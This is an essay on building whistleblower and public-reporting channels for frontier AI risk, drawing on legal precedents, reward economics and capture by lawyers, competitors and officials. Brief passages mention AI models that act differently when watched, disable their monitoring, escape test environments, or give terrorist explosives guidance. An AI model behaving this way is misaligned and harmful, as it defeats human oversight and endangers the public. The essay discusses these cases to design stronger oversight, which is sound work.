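California used to let uninjured people sue under its unfair competition law. Goldberg and Hansen list some of the results. Lawyers sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate", travel agents for leaving licence numbers off their websites, and nail salons for using one bottle of polish on several customers. Goldberg and Hansen also include a suit over Subway sandwiches that were half an inch short, but that dispute dates from 2013, nine years after California changed the rule, so it can't have contributed to the change.

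They also describe private lawyers multiplying a fine by the number of misleading advertisements, but only public officials could collect civil penalties under the unfair competition law. Private lawyers could instead press for settlements, because a small business would often rather pay a few thousand dollars than hire a lawyer to defend itself. The best-known offender, a Beverly Hills firm called the Trevor Law Group, sued large numbers of garages and restaurants and then offered to settle. It took many of its allegations against garages from a state regulator's website, so the authorities already knew about them. The attorney general sued the firm under the same law, and its three lawyers gave up their licences in 2003.

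In November 2004, voters approved Proposition 64, which limited private suits under the law to people who had lost money or property. Public officials kept their power to sue. The measure stopped the shakedowns, but it restricts who can sue regardless of whether their claim is sound.

Under Proposition 64, a judge would have dismissed Marc Kasky's lawsuit against Nike without considering whether his accusations were true, because he did not claim that Nike had harmed him. Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued in 1998 over allegedly false statements by Nike about working conditions in the Asian factories that produced its shoes. California's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 2002, and Nike settled the following year by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. No court decided whether the statements were false. A claim that an AI developer had misled the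 public about its safety testing would be very similar to Kasky's, and California's attorney general made such a claim against OpenAI in 2026.

Colombia's constitution lets anyone bring a "popular action", which asks a judge to protect a collective interest such as public safety, the environment or honest administration. A 1998 law paid a successful plaintiff between 10 and 150 times the monthly minimum wage, or 15 percent of the money recovered in some corruption cases. Critics complained that professional plaintiffs were filing near-identical claims against one local government after another. Congress abolished the payments in December 2010 but kept the right to sue, and the Constitutional Court upheld the repeal in 2011.

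Only plaintiffs who won were paid, so the payments did little to encourage claims that judges could recognize as false. They encouraged people to look for violations that were easy to prove and to find again in the next town. Smaller payments for repeated claims, or a single case covering many towns, might have dealt with this while still rewarding people who uncovered serious dangers. Congress instead ended all payments, including those for the corruption cases that most needed an insider.

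Colombia removed the financial reward for bringing a case but still let anyone bring one, while California still let lawyers earn fees but required a client who had suffered a loss. For dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, Colombia's choice does less damage, because an unpaid volunteer can still bring the case.

### Why a successful lie does the most harm

Rejecting a worthless report takes staff some time. A false report that succeeds also makes the law a weaker deterrent, as the economics of whistleblower rewards explains.

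A company decides whether to obey a rule by comparing what it gains from breaking it with the extra punishment it can expect. It will obey if

*(g − i) × F > b*

where:

- *g* is the chance of a sanction if the company breaks the rule;
- *i* is the chance of a sanction if it obeys;
- *F* is the size of the sanction;
- *b* is what it gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule is $10 million, and the authorities catch 40 percent of violators and never punish the innocent. Breaking the rule then adds $4 million to a company's expected penalty. Now suppose a reward for reporting brings in more reports. The authorities catch 50 percent of violators, but they also believe some false reports and punish 15 percent of companies that obeyed. Violators are now only 35 percentage points more likely to be punished than companies that obeyed, so breaking the rule adds only $3.5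 million. Companies have less reason to obey, even though the authorities catch more violators. If false reports led to punishment for only 2 percent of innocent companies, breaking the rule would add $4.8 million, and the reward would have given companies more reason to obey.

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), Yehonatan Givati treats the size of the reward as a compromise, because a larger payment persuades informants who have a lot to lose but also makes it more tempting to invent a violation. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2021), Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo also model courts and penalties for lying. They conclude that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, which in turn require tougher penalties for fabricated reports. Both measures depend on courts that can tell true reports from false ones, and where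 courts are unreliable, a reward programme may do more harm than good. Buccirossi and his colleagues also observe that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes.

Whether an AI regulator could be that accurate depends on what records companies keep. A model may not repeat its behaviour when an investigator is watching, but logs can confirm or refute an informant's claim that it disabled its monitoring on a particular night. A legal duty to keep those logs would help honest informants and protect honest companies against invented reports.

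### What each filter would lose

A filter should be judged by how many good reports it removes, as well as by the usual measure of how many bad ones it removes. In the worked example, the regulator starts with 250 sound tips a year.

| Filter | Bad reports it removes | Sound reports it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Casual and mass-produced ones | Perhaps 165 of 250, if people react as British workers did to tribunal fees |
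| Sworn statement | Lies and careless claims | Some from people who fear exposure or don't know the rule |
| Notice to the company | Violations the company will fix | Few based on public documents; potentially many from insiders |
| Penalty for lying | Lies only | Few if it covers only deliberate lies, more if it also catches mistakes |
| Expert triage | All four kinds | 25 of 250 by assumption; the real rate is unknown |

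The best evidence on fees comes from British employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers. In 2013 the government began charging workers up to £1,200 to bring a claim, partly to discourage weak ones. Claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court, which struck the fees down in 2017, found that a smaller share of claims succeeded after the fees were introduced. That share should have risen if the fees had mainly discouraged weak claims. Many workers with good cases had evidently decided that the likely award didn't justify the cost. An engineer reporting a public danger has even less reason to pay, since she would usually gain nothing personally. A small refundable deposit would discourage fewer good reports and might stop someone from sending 38 reports a day, but it could make anonymous reporting harder.

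Sworn statements are free to file and make people think before they accuse anyone, but requiring them can exclude useful informants. National Law Review describes a person whom SEC investigators treated as a whistleblower throughout a case, even though the person had not filed the required form, which includes a sworn declaration. After staff explained the rule, the informant hired a lawyer and filed the form, and the SEC waived the earlier failure. Someone who had helped less might not have received a waiver. The missing form put only the award at risk, because the SEC had already used the information. An AI regulator could likewise accept unsworn reports from everyone and require an oath only from those who want payment.

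Notice periods suit outsiders such as the Midas Project, which relied on public documents and didn't need secrecy. But notice could reveal an insider's identity and give the company time to delete logs. The seal on qui tam cases avoids both problems while the government investigates.

Penalties for lying seem to be the fairest filter because they fall on liars, but it is difficult to set them high enough. Suppose a successful report earns $2 million and a fabricated one has a 2 percent chance of success. A fabricated report then earns $40,000 on average. If the authorities punish one failed liar in ten, the penalty has to be about $400,000 to offset that expected gain.

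An honest informant also faces that penalty if officials mistake her error for a lie. If her report has an 80 percent chance of failing, and officials make that mistake in 5 percent of failures, the penalty costs her $16,000 on average. A cautious person might give the small chance of ruin much more weight than that average does. If officials could detect more lies, they could set a lower penalty, which is another reason to keep good records. The SEC uses a milder sanction for a related abuse. It can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. That rule applies to claims for awards, so it would not stop someone who sent thousands of tips without claiming one.

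Expert triage is the most expensive filter, but it is the only one that can deal with all four kinds of bad report, because a person who understands the subject can correct a mistake, forward a misdirected complaint or set aside a trivial one. Beri and Baker recommend giving an AI whistleblower office enough staff and funding for triage, partly because people are more likely to report if they think the office handles tips well.

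The filter's error rate is hard to measure. In the worked example, the regulator rejects about 23,500 tips, of which 25 are sound. An auditor who fully investigated a random 500 of them would more likely than not find no sound tips, and might wrongly conclude that the filter was perfect. An easier check would be to slip in test reports that describe real past incidents with the names changed, much as airports send inspectors through security with fake weapons. If staff rejected three of 20 such reports, the regulator would have a rough estimate of what share of real warnings it was rejecting.

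## Who can take control of a reporting channel?

Disguised test reports can show whether a regulator's staff accidentally miss real warnings, but they are less useful if the regulator is reluctant to investigate a particular company. Officials deal with the same large companies for years and may hope to work for them later, so critics often suspect agencies of deliberately ignoring warnings about them. That suspicion is the main argument for letting outsiders start an investigation.

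Some of the best evidence for it comes from qui tam cases. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, built a database of the unsealed cases filed since 1986. Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom on Qui Tam* reports that the Justice Department was less likely to join a case when the defendant was a Fortune 100 company or a leading defence contractor. Its choice mattered, because roughly 90 percent of the cases it joined succeeded and roughly 90 percent of those it turned down failed.

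In *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, Engstrom (2013) mostly rejects claims that the department chose cases for partisan reasons or ignored their merits, but finds that limited resources and the defendant's corporate power influenced its choices. A large company can pay for years of litigation, so a department short of lawyers may get more done by pursuing smaller companies. Frontier developers would also be expensive to litigate against, so a regulator could avoid them without any improper motive.

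An outside trigger lets the public bypass such a regulator, but it also gives power to the people who learn to use it best and to the officials who decide which reports succeed. Any of these groups could take control of the channel for its own ends.

### Specialist lawyers and former officials

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used freedom of information requests to find out who had represented successful informants in the SEC's reward programme and a similar one at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) concludes that the two agencies have in effect privatised the job of sorting tips. Informants with lawyers did better than those without, and lawyers who used to work at the SEC did better than almost anybody.

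*The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Platt's summary of an earlier draft, gives figures for awards through 2020. Informants with lawyers won twice as many SEC awards as those without, and five times as much money. One firm accounted for a fifth of the money the SEC paid out, and one firm accounted for two-thirds at the CFTC. About a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of its own former lawyers. Platt estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries kept as much as $300 million of the awards, which could have paid for roughly four times as many SEC staff to sift tips.

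Whistleblower Network News examined the same SEC records and found no favouritism. Clients of 64 law firms had won awards, and more than 80 percent of those firms had never employed a former SEC lawyer. Another 54 winners had no lawyer. The site isn't neutral, since a prominent whistleblower lawyer handled its request for the records.

Both sets of numbers can be right, because the site counts firms and winners while Platt counts dollars. Platt also writes that one former SEC official had dominated the programme for a decade, so much of that quarter probably went to that lawyer's clients. That is weak evidence that the SEC favours its former staff in general, though inside contacts may have helped that lawyer. Several former officials have said publicly that they stay close to enforcement staff and learn about confidential investigations that way, although Whistleblower Network News thinks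 they were exaggerating to attract clients. *Going Dark(er)* notes that the SEC doesn't disclose the extent of these contacts or how they affect its decisions, though doing so could help settle the matter.

The records also cover only informants who won. If good lawyers turn away weak cases, their clients will do better even when staff read every tip with equal care.

Qui tam cases offer a better test, because the court files eventually become public and include the suits that failed. In *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, Engstrom (2012) studied more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. Specialist law firms won more often than less experienced ones and uncovered larger frauds. Repeat plaintiffs, who brought nearly a fifth of all suits, won less often than people who sued once, but recovered much more when they won. Many were outside investigators, and a rule excluding them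 would have cost the government money.

Another possible explanation for the specialists' higher success rate is that the Justice Department prefers to join cases from firms it knows. Since the cases it joins nearly always succeed, those firms could win more often even if their cases were no better. The larger frauds in their cases are harder to explain by familiarity.

Disclosure is the only safeguard the SEC has used much, and it has done so inconsistently. Its 2022 report left out how many award winners were insiders and how many were outsiders, which every earlier report had included. That breakdown was available again by 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers’ Role in Whistleblower Programs* (2024) describes Platt's proposal to regulate whistleblower lawyers directly, as the law already does for lawyers who bring securities class actions. The SEC programme has not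 tested this idea.

Few lawyers understand both whistleblowing and frontier AI, so a handful of firms would probably dominate an AI reward programme from the start. This could improve the average report, based on Engstrom's evidence, but the firms' dominance would become dangerous if officials stopped reading tips from engineers without lawyers.

### Competitors

Drug companies provide the clearest example of capture. Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refrain from an action. Brand-name drug companies have used these petitions to request extra tests on cheap generics that were close to approval. Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi's *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition* puts the value of a five-month delay at hundreds of millions of dollars for a best-selling drug.

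Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined 124 petitions of this type filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies made up 92 percent of the petitioners. The FDA's own figures, in FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, show a lower rate of denial:

| | Carrier and Minniti | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions covered | Filed 2011–2015 | Resolved in fiscal years 2008–2023 |
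| Number of outcomes | 109 | 265 |
| Denied | 92% | 71% |
| Granted | 8% | 4% |
| Granted in part | Counted as granted or denied | 22% |
| Withdrawn | Left out | 3% |

The difference comes mainly from the mixed decisions. Carrier and Minniti read 23 of them and judged that the FDA had essentially refused 17. In one, it rejected every substantive request about an eye drug but agreed to disclose its testing methods, so the decision was technically a partial grant. If the FDA's 58 mixed decisions split the same way, its overall denial rate would be about 90 percent.

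The timing of the petitions suggests bad faith more strongly than their high denial rate does, since people can be sincere and wrong. Feldman and colleagues matched petitions filed between 2000 and 2012 with the generic drugs they affected. They found that petitions were most often filed in the last six months before the FDA approved the generic, although approval took about four years on average. A company worried about safety would usually have reason to speak up earlier.

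Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, petitioned the FDA against a generic version in July 2012. It filed a second petition on the same subject in August and withdrew the first in October. The FDA denied the second petition 191 days after Purdue filed the first, longer than the 150 days the law allows for an answer. Purdue then asked the agency to reconsider.

Congress had tried to stop this in 2007 with a law that required petitioners to certify that their petition wasn't frivolous, state when they first learned of the problem and name whoever was paying them. It set a deadline for the FDA to answer and let the agency dismiss a petition without a full review if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face. The agency also couldn't delay approving a generic drug because of a petition unless public health required it.

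These safeguards did not stop late petitions. Feldman and colleagues found that the share of petitions that companies filed within 18 months of a generic's approval rose from 41 percent before the reform to 56 percent after it. Naming the funder was unlikely to work because everyone already knew the brand-name company was behind the petition. According to Carrier and Minniti, by 2016 the FDA had never used its power to dismiss petitions quickly.

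The FDA's reports through 2015 listed only six petitions that had delayed generic drugs. Those petitions delayed eight drugs by between 9 and 138 days. Carrier and Minniti consider the agency's definition of delay too narrow. They note that the FDA sometimes answers a petition on the day it approves the generic, which suggests the approval might have been waiting for the answer.

The FDA toughened its policy in guidance drafted in October 2018 and completed in September 2019, under which it would publicly identify petitions meant mainly to cause delay and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission. FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* describes one such petition, which the agency rejected and referred within 37 days in late 2021. The agency resolved 28 petitions in fiscal year 2017 and three in 2023, and it thinks the guidance may have contributed to the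 decline. The number fell sharply in the year after the draft appeared, which is consistent with that explanation, but nobody has separated the effect of the guidance from other causes.

The deadline also had the unintended effect of pulling FDA staff away from other work, including answering other citizen petitions, some of which raise safety concerns. Because the deadline covers only petitions about pending generic or similar applications, companies with a commercial motive could get an answer sooner than a doctor worried about a drug already on sale.

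Banning competitors from filing reports would still be a mistake, because they sometimes know about real dangers. In 2011 Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark Generics asked the FDA to limit impurities in oxycodone products that might damage DNA. The agency granted the main part of the request. The petitioners were right about the danger, although the agency already knew of it and had been working on the impurities since 2002.

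Competitors have a mixed record in qui tam cases as well. Tushnet's *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (2012) notes Engstrom's finding that they often win but recover little, perhaps because the suit is part of a larger business dispute. Short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, have a similar motive to accuse it. PLI's *The Short Seller Enrichment Commission* discusses a later paper in which Platt documents short sellers' use of the SEC's reward programme.

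A rival AI company would gain less from a petition today than a drug company does, because no American agency has to approve a frontier model before release. If a law gave a regulator power to hold back a release, the incentive to petition would grow quickly. Frontier models are soon replaced, so even a few weeks' delay could be worth a lot to a competitor.

### The gatekeeper

Indian judges can open a public interest case without a petition. Supreme Court Observer counted 46 cases that the country's Supreme Court took up on its own motion between 1990 and 2021, including 12 that began with media reports. Because the court takes up so few of the many possible subjects, a judge's interests can influence the choice more than the seriousness of the problem.

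The legal scholar Anuj Bhuwania argues in *Courting the People* (2017) that public interest litigation is dangerous because of the informality its admirers praise. A judge can choose a cause, appoint a lawyer to help the court, broaden the case and issue orders affecting people who never had a hearing. Bhuwania's main examples come from Delhi, where such cases led to the demolition of slums. The original petitioner can also lose control of the case. Sheela Barse, a journalist, had sued over children in Indian jails. When she tried to withdraw in 1988 because of the delays, the Supreme Court removed her and continued the case.

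Judges who favour informality can cite the quarry workers in Haryana, who would have lost under ordinary procedure. Their example justifies helping a weak party prove its case, but not ordering someone's home demolished without hearing from them.

Quick decisions without reasons may also favour people who can afford famous lawyers. Khaitan studied 1,100 randomly selected civil cases in which someone asked the Indian Supreme Court for permission to appeal. The judges were more likely to admit a case if a "senior advocate", an official rank for eminent and usually expensive lawyers, appeared at the hearing. But having one there poorly predicted whether the appeal would succeed. Because these cases were appeals rather than letters, the finding is only indirect evidence about public interest cases. Khaitan suggests deciding most admissions on written arguments alone.

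In January 2018, four senior judges of India's Supreme Court held a press conference to complain that the chief justice was assigning important cases to benches he preferred. The court then began publishing a list of which judges would hear each type of case, but the chief justice kept public interest cases and petitions sent by letter for himself. The list made his control over these cases visible to outsiders but did not reduce it.

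Under Iftikhar Chaudhry, chief justice of Pakistan for most of the period from 2005 to 2013, a human rights office inside the Supreme Court received letters from the public, and the court opened cases on its own motion in response to some of them. It demanded answers about people whom the intelligence agencies had allegedly abducted, a danger that few other officials would investigate. It also opened a case over two bottles of alcohol in an actress's luggage. *27th Amendment from CPE lens*, a commentary in The News, accuses the court of exceeding its limits over several decades, from removing elected prime ministers to fixing prices.

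In 2023 Pakistan's parliament passed a law to spread this power among the court's three most senior judges. As a committee, they would decide which cases the court opened on its own motion and who heard them. The law also created a right of appeal. A bench led by the chief justice, Umar Ata Bandial, suspended the law before it took effect, but the full court upheld most of it that October under a new chief justice.

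The reform had only about a year to work before October 2024, when the 26th Amendment to Pakistan's constitution barred the Supreme Court from acting on its own initiative. JURIST's *the new 26th Amendment’s drastic impact on Pakistan’s courts* (2024) reports that the amendment also gave a leading role in choosing the chief justice to a parliamentary committee on which the government would always have a majority. The committee meets in private.

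In November 2025, Pakistan's 27th Amendment moved rights cases to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The court can hear such a case only if somebody files an application (The Gazette of Pakistan, *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025*, 2025). The president appointed its first judges on the prime minister's advice. Two Supreme Court justices resigned in protest (JURIST, *two Supreme Court justices resign in protest of 27th Constitutional Amendment*, 2025). Malik (2025) argues in *Shifting the Scales* that the amendment strengthened the executive's control over judicial appointments.

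Parliament weakened the 2023 safeguards at about the same time. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Supreme Court (Practice and Procedure) Amendment Act, 2025* removes the section on appeals. The committee that assigns the Supreme Court's remaining cases now consists of the chief justice, the next most senior judge and a third judge whom the chief justice picks. It decides by majority, so the chief justice needs only that nominee's support.

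Requiring an application prevents judges from picking cases out of the morning newspaper. But Pakistan's new channel is at least as easy to capture as the captured one it replaced. The government chose the first judges, and many of the abuses that people would want to report to them are the government's own.

### The government of the day

Critics have similarly accused the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of choosing OpenAI and Anthropic for political reasons in its inquiries into AI companies. The agency has not publicly explained its choice.

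The attacks that both companies had disclosed are enough to explain, without politics, why the FTC started with these two. The Republican attorneys general of Iowa and Alabama and the Democratic attorney general of California also took an interest, and the European Commission questioned both companies. Politics could still have influenced the timing or breadth of the FTC's demands.

A better test would be whether the FTC ignored a company with a comparable record, but outsiders can't apply it because developers have had no general duty to disclose such incidents. A company that hid its escapes would look safer than one that reported them. An agency that investigates only the incidents it hears about may therefore punish openness, even if it doesn't mean to favour anyone.

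American law has some safeguards against political investigations. No more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to the same party, so the minority can publish its objections. President Trump weakened this safeguard in March 2025 by removing both Democratic commissioners. Companies can also challenge a demand for documents in court. Judges usually ask only whether the subject is within the agency's authority and the demand is reasonable, but they sometimes examine the motive. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

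A court can review a subpoena, but it has much less to review when an agency quietly leaves a favoured company alone. An outside petition would help, because if the FTC had to give reasons for refusing to investigate a third developer, the public could compare those reasons with its treatment of the first two. Having several independent authorities also makes political control harder. The White House can influence the FTC, but it can't tell California's attorney general to drop a lawsuit, though Congress could override the state laws the lawsuit relies on.

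### How exposed is each mechanism?

| Mechanism | Specialist lawyers | Competitors | Gatekeeper | Government of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed standing | High if winners can collect fees or payments | High, since a rival may be able to sue | Low, since a judge normally has to rule | Low, though officials can sometimes block a suit with their own |
| Informant reward, SEC type | High | Moderate | High, since staff choose tips in private | High |
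| Qui tam | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, since officials can seek dismissal |
| Letter petition with no duty to answer | Low | Low | Very high | High if it appoints the gatekeeper |
| Petition with a deadline and reasons | Moderate | High if the petition can delay a rival | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are judgements, and the details of a law can change them. Relaxed standing looks safest from control by officials partly because American federal courts generally assign cases to judges at random. But plaintiffs can weaken this safeguard by filing at a courthouse with only one or two judges. In 2024 the federal judiciary's policymaking body recommended spreading certain major cases among judges across a whole district, but a Texas district known for such filings declined to change its rules.

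The letter petition is the easiest channel for a single person to control. One judge or official can ignore thousands of letters and pick a favourite, and outsiders can't tell whether the choice was fair. A duty to answer limits that discretion, but the FDA found that it also lets a company with good lawyers take up the agency's time. The risk from competitors is greatest when filing a petition can itself delay a product, and much smaller when the product stays on sale until the agency decides.

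Both officials and specialists can exploit reward programmes like the SEC's, because staff make decisions in private and the payments are large. These programmes are also the hardest to check from outside, because the secrecy that protects informants also hides how the agency treated their reports.

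## How should a reporting channel for frontier AI risk be built?

People learn about AI dangers in different ways, so a reporting channel that suits one person may be useless to another. Three hypothetical reports show where lawsuits, rewards and petitions would fail, and what it would take to get the information to an official who can act on it.

### Three test reports

An engineer schedules computing jobs at a large developer in California. The company promises in its published framework to check whether each new model can escape its test environment. She can see that nobody ran the check on the latest model, although the company has announced that it followed its framework. If she is right, the company has broken SB 53.

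An employee who learns that her company has broken a safety promise can't sue, because the breach hasn't harmed her. A citizen-suit clause would let her into state court, but she would have to accuse her employer publicly while still working there. An SEC-style reward program would pay her nothing, because the penalty would be too small to qualify. She can call the attorney general's hotline, but nobody has to act on her report. Requiring the attorney general's office to answer within weeks would help her most. An investigator might need only the test logs to find out whether she was right.

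A watchdog group compares the company's framework with the documents published alongside the new model and finds that a required assessment of loss of control is missing. California's unfair competition law might let the group sue if it had diverted staff to deal with the problem, though the company would argue that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A reward would change little, because the group already wants to report. A petition fits best because the evidence is public, the remedy is obvious and the group doesn't mind the company seeing its name. But the attorney general doesn't have to reply to a petition. A petition clause with a deadline would get the group a decision, and a citizen-suit clause would let it go to court if the decision was a bad one.

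Suppose an evaluator works for a nonprofit that tests unreleased models under an agreement with the developer. He finds that a model gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The example is adapted from the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which used it to criticise an early draft of SB 53. The law that passed has the same gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover help with conventional weapons. Suppose too that the company's framework doesn't mention explosives either, and the company plans to release the model anyway.

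None of the three mechanisms works for the evaluator. A court has no violation to examine, a reward programme has no sanction to share, and a petition would ask an official to use a power the official may not have. SB 53 doesn't protect him, and his confidentiality agreement may forbid him to speak. Several parts of the law would have to change before his report could lead to official scrutiny.

### Danger without a violation

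The Institute for Law & AI proposes protecting anyone who reports what they believe in good faith to be a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Federal employees and employees in Illinois and New York already have similar protection.

The expert group that advised Governor Newsom on AI policy took a similar view. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risks even when no law has been broken, such as when a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had warned against making a breach of company policy a condition of protection, because a company could then limit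 what its staff could report by adopting a weaker policy. SB 53 has some of this weakness, since much of what it enforces is the developer's own framework.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the problem by proposing to protect reports of illegal conduct and significant risks to the public, as well as reports of broken public commitments. Employees of a company with a weak policy would still be protected if they reported a significant risk.

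Companies could fairly object that a standard based on danger is vague. Some people who work on AI think the whole industry is dangerous, and a law that protected every expression of that view would give officials little to investigate. The word "specific" should exclude most such statements, because a colleague who thinks the company is moving too fast can't name a model, a test and a result, as the evaluator can. Judges also have about three decades of experience applying the phrase to federal employees, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). It proposes amendments to Senator Grassley's bill and comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank.

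Grassley's bill uses the phrase but adds a condition, that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues would delete this condition, arguing that a whistleblower would have to prove two things instead of one and that a company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. The criticism seems right, particularly for outside evaluators, who see a test result but may never learn what the company did about it.

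Protecting the evaluator from retaliation would not give anyone the power to act on his report. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to good legislation, say that an agency able to act is as important as protection. California's attorney general normally investigates suspected violations, but in this case there may be no violation. The legislature could give an office a narrow power to see a developer's test records and question its staff after a credible report of a substantial and specific danger. The office couldn't fine anyone for lawful conduct, but it could warn the governor, other agencies or the legislature before the model was released. Developers would probably call this a search without suspicion, but nuclear and bank inspectors have comparable access all the time, and this office would have it only after a report.

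### Employees, contractors, evaluators and volunteers

Grassley's bill covers independent contractors, but Gitau and colleagues point out that this may not help people like the evaluator. He works for the nonprofit, which may have an unpaid partnership with the developer, and he has no contract with the developer himself. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement.

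The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, suggests that such details matter. According to two senators who helped write its whistleblower provision, by 2010 officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Insiders went unprotected for years before Congress added subsidiaries and the Supreme Court ruled, in 2014, that the law also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

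Bommasani and colleagues note that covering contractors and third parties costs more because developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. The added cost is probably modest for a large developer, which must already run an anonymous channel for some of its employees.

An outside evaluator is harder to protect than an employee. The developer can end its partnership with his nonprofit or ask for a different person next time, and a court can't restore him to a job he never had there. Gitau and colleagues would extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence his work through a contract. They would also presume that any harmful action within 90 days of a report was retaliation, so a developer that cut off access a month after a report would have to prove it had another reason.

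But as long as outside testing is voluntary, a developer could respond to such a law by inviting fewer evaluators or more agreeable ones. The protection would work better where the law requires an outside audit, as Illinois law will from 2028.

Safety researchers need a different clarification, because reporting problems is part of their job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer might argue that a researcher who reported a problem was only doing her work, not blowing the whistle. They propose protecting such reports explicitly.

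Volunteers who test released models also risk a ban or a lawsuit for exposing a flaw. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a legal promise that good-faith testers would not be punished. A safe harbour would bring in more evidence about released models, but volunteers still couldn't see unreleased ones.

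Someone the law covers may still be unable to risk reporting. Many employees of American AI companies are in the country on visas that depend on their employer. Gitau and colleagues propose letting workers whose visas are at risk because of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while their complaints are pending.

### Where reports should go

Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office specifically for AI whistleblowers. They expect it to reassure companies that officials will handle trade secrets carefully, and whistleblowers that somebody will use the information they send. It would also give the government a set procedure for passing urgent information to the people who need it.

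The Institute for Law & AI adds that companies would worry even less about trade secrets if this office were the only permitted recipient of protected reports. Relying on one office would be a mistake, because a single reluctant director could close the whole channel. Grassley's bill, which protects reports to several recipients, is safer.

One office can still be the usual place to report if it doesn't have sole control of the reports it receives. California could require the office to copy every insider's report to the attorney general on the day it arrives. Illinois will send developers' own incident reports to two authorities at once. A second recipient makes it harder for one official to bury a report, but it also means more people hold sensitive information.

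Whistleblowers also tend to report to different recipients over time. In the thirty cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent of the last reports went outside it. These were famous cases and may not be typical, but a law that protects only one stage of reporting will still leave many people unprotected at the next.

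Going to the press is the most disputed step. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if earlier reports had led to no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the whistleblower reasonably believed that other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. They would not protect disclosures of classified information. They acknowledge that American law has no precedent for letting employees take a disclosure directly to the public.

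Wilson and colleagues would let people share trade secrets with oversight bodies but not with the public. The two proposals are compatible if the whistleblower can tell a journalist that a danger exists without publishing the technical details. For example, the evaluator could say that a company was about to release a model that helps terrorists, but he shouldn't publish the model's instructions.

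### Deadlines, answers and appeals

Ganz and Koch want any authority that receives reports to have fixed deadlines for acknowledging and answering them, as under the European directive, which normally allows three months for an answer. They think people don't report mainly because they believe nothing will happen.

Beri and Baker's cases don't quite support that ranking. Doubt that anyone would act was present in 40 to 83 percent of them, fear of retaliation in 43 to 83 percent, and social pressure in 47 to 77 percent. These ranges overlap too much to put any of the three first, and they are wide because the sources often didn't reveal what had worried the whistleblower. The cases suggest that a duty to answer would address one common concern, the doubt that anyone would act, but not the other two.

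Three months is also too long to handle a report of a skipped test on a model that the company will release next week. The office could adopt a shorter limit for urgent reports, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers requests for immediate action first. Two working days would be enough to decide whether to ask the company for a log.

A deadline for deciding whistleblower complaints needs a consequence if the agency misses it. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a Boeing employee who complained that the company had retaliated against him for raising safety concerns. The Labor Department's investigation took nearly four years, and about three more passed before he gave sworn testimony. He died before he finished testifying. Wilson and colleagues would let a whistleblower take a retaliation complaint to federal court if the department had not decided it within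 180 days.

The same idea could work for the report itself. If the office missed its deadline, the report could pass automatically to an independent reviewer, and the office would lose control of the case. Officials would then have some reason to send hasty refusals just before the deadline, so refusals should also be open to review.

Ganz and Koch ask for independent fact-finders, clear deadlines and public reporting, but not for a right to challenge a refusal to investigate. Courts are a poor place for most such challenges, because a federal plaintiff would have to show a personal injury and a public hearing could expose an insider. An inspector general or a small independent panel could read the confidential file and, if the reasons for refusing were bad, order the office to look again. Neither would have to decide whether the company was guilty.

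Reviewing refused reports would be manageable in a channel for insiders. If the channel received 200 reports a year and refused 160, and a quarter of the people refused asked for a review, it would have 40 reviews to do. At 40 hours each, they would take 1,600 hours, slightly less than one employee's working year. A form open to the public could produce far more requests, so outsiders might have to supply specific facts before they could ask for a review.

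### Anonymity

Beri and Baker recommend letting people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. Only four of the thirty whistleblowers in their sample are known to have sought anonymity, and two of those were later exposed. The number is probably low because of how they chose the sample, since people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous.

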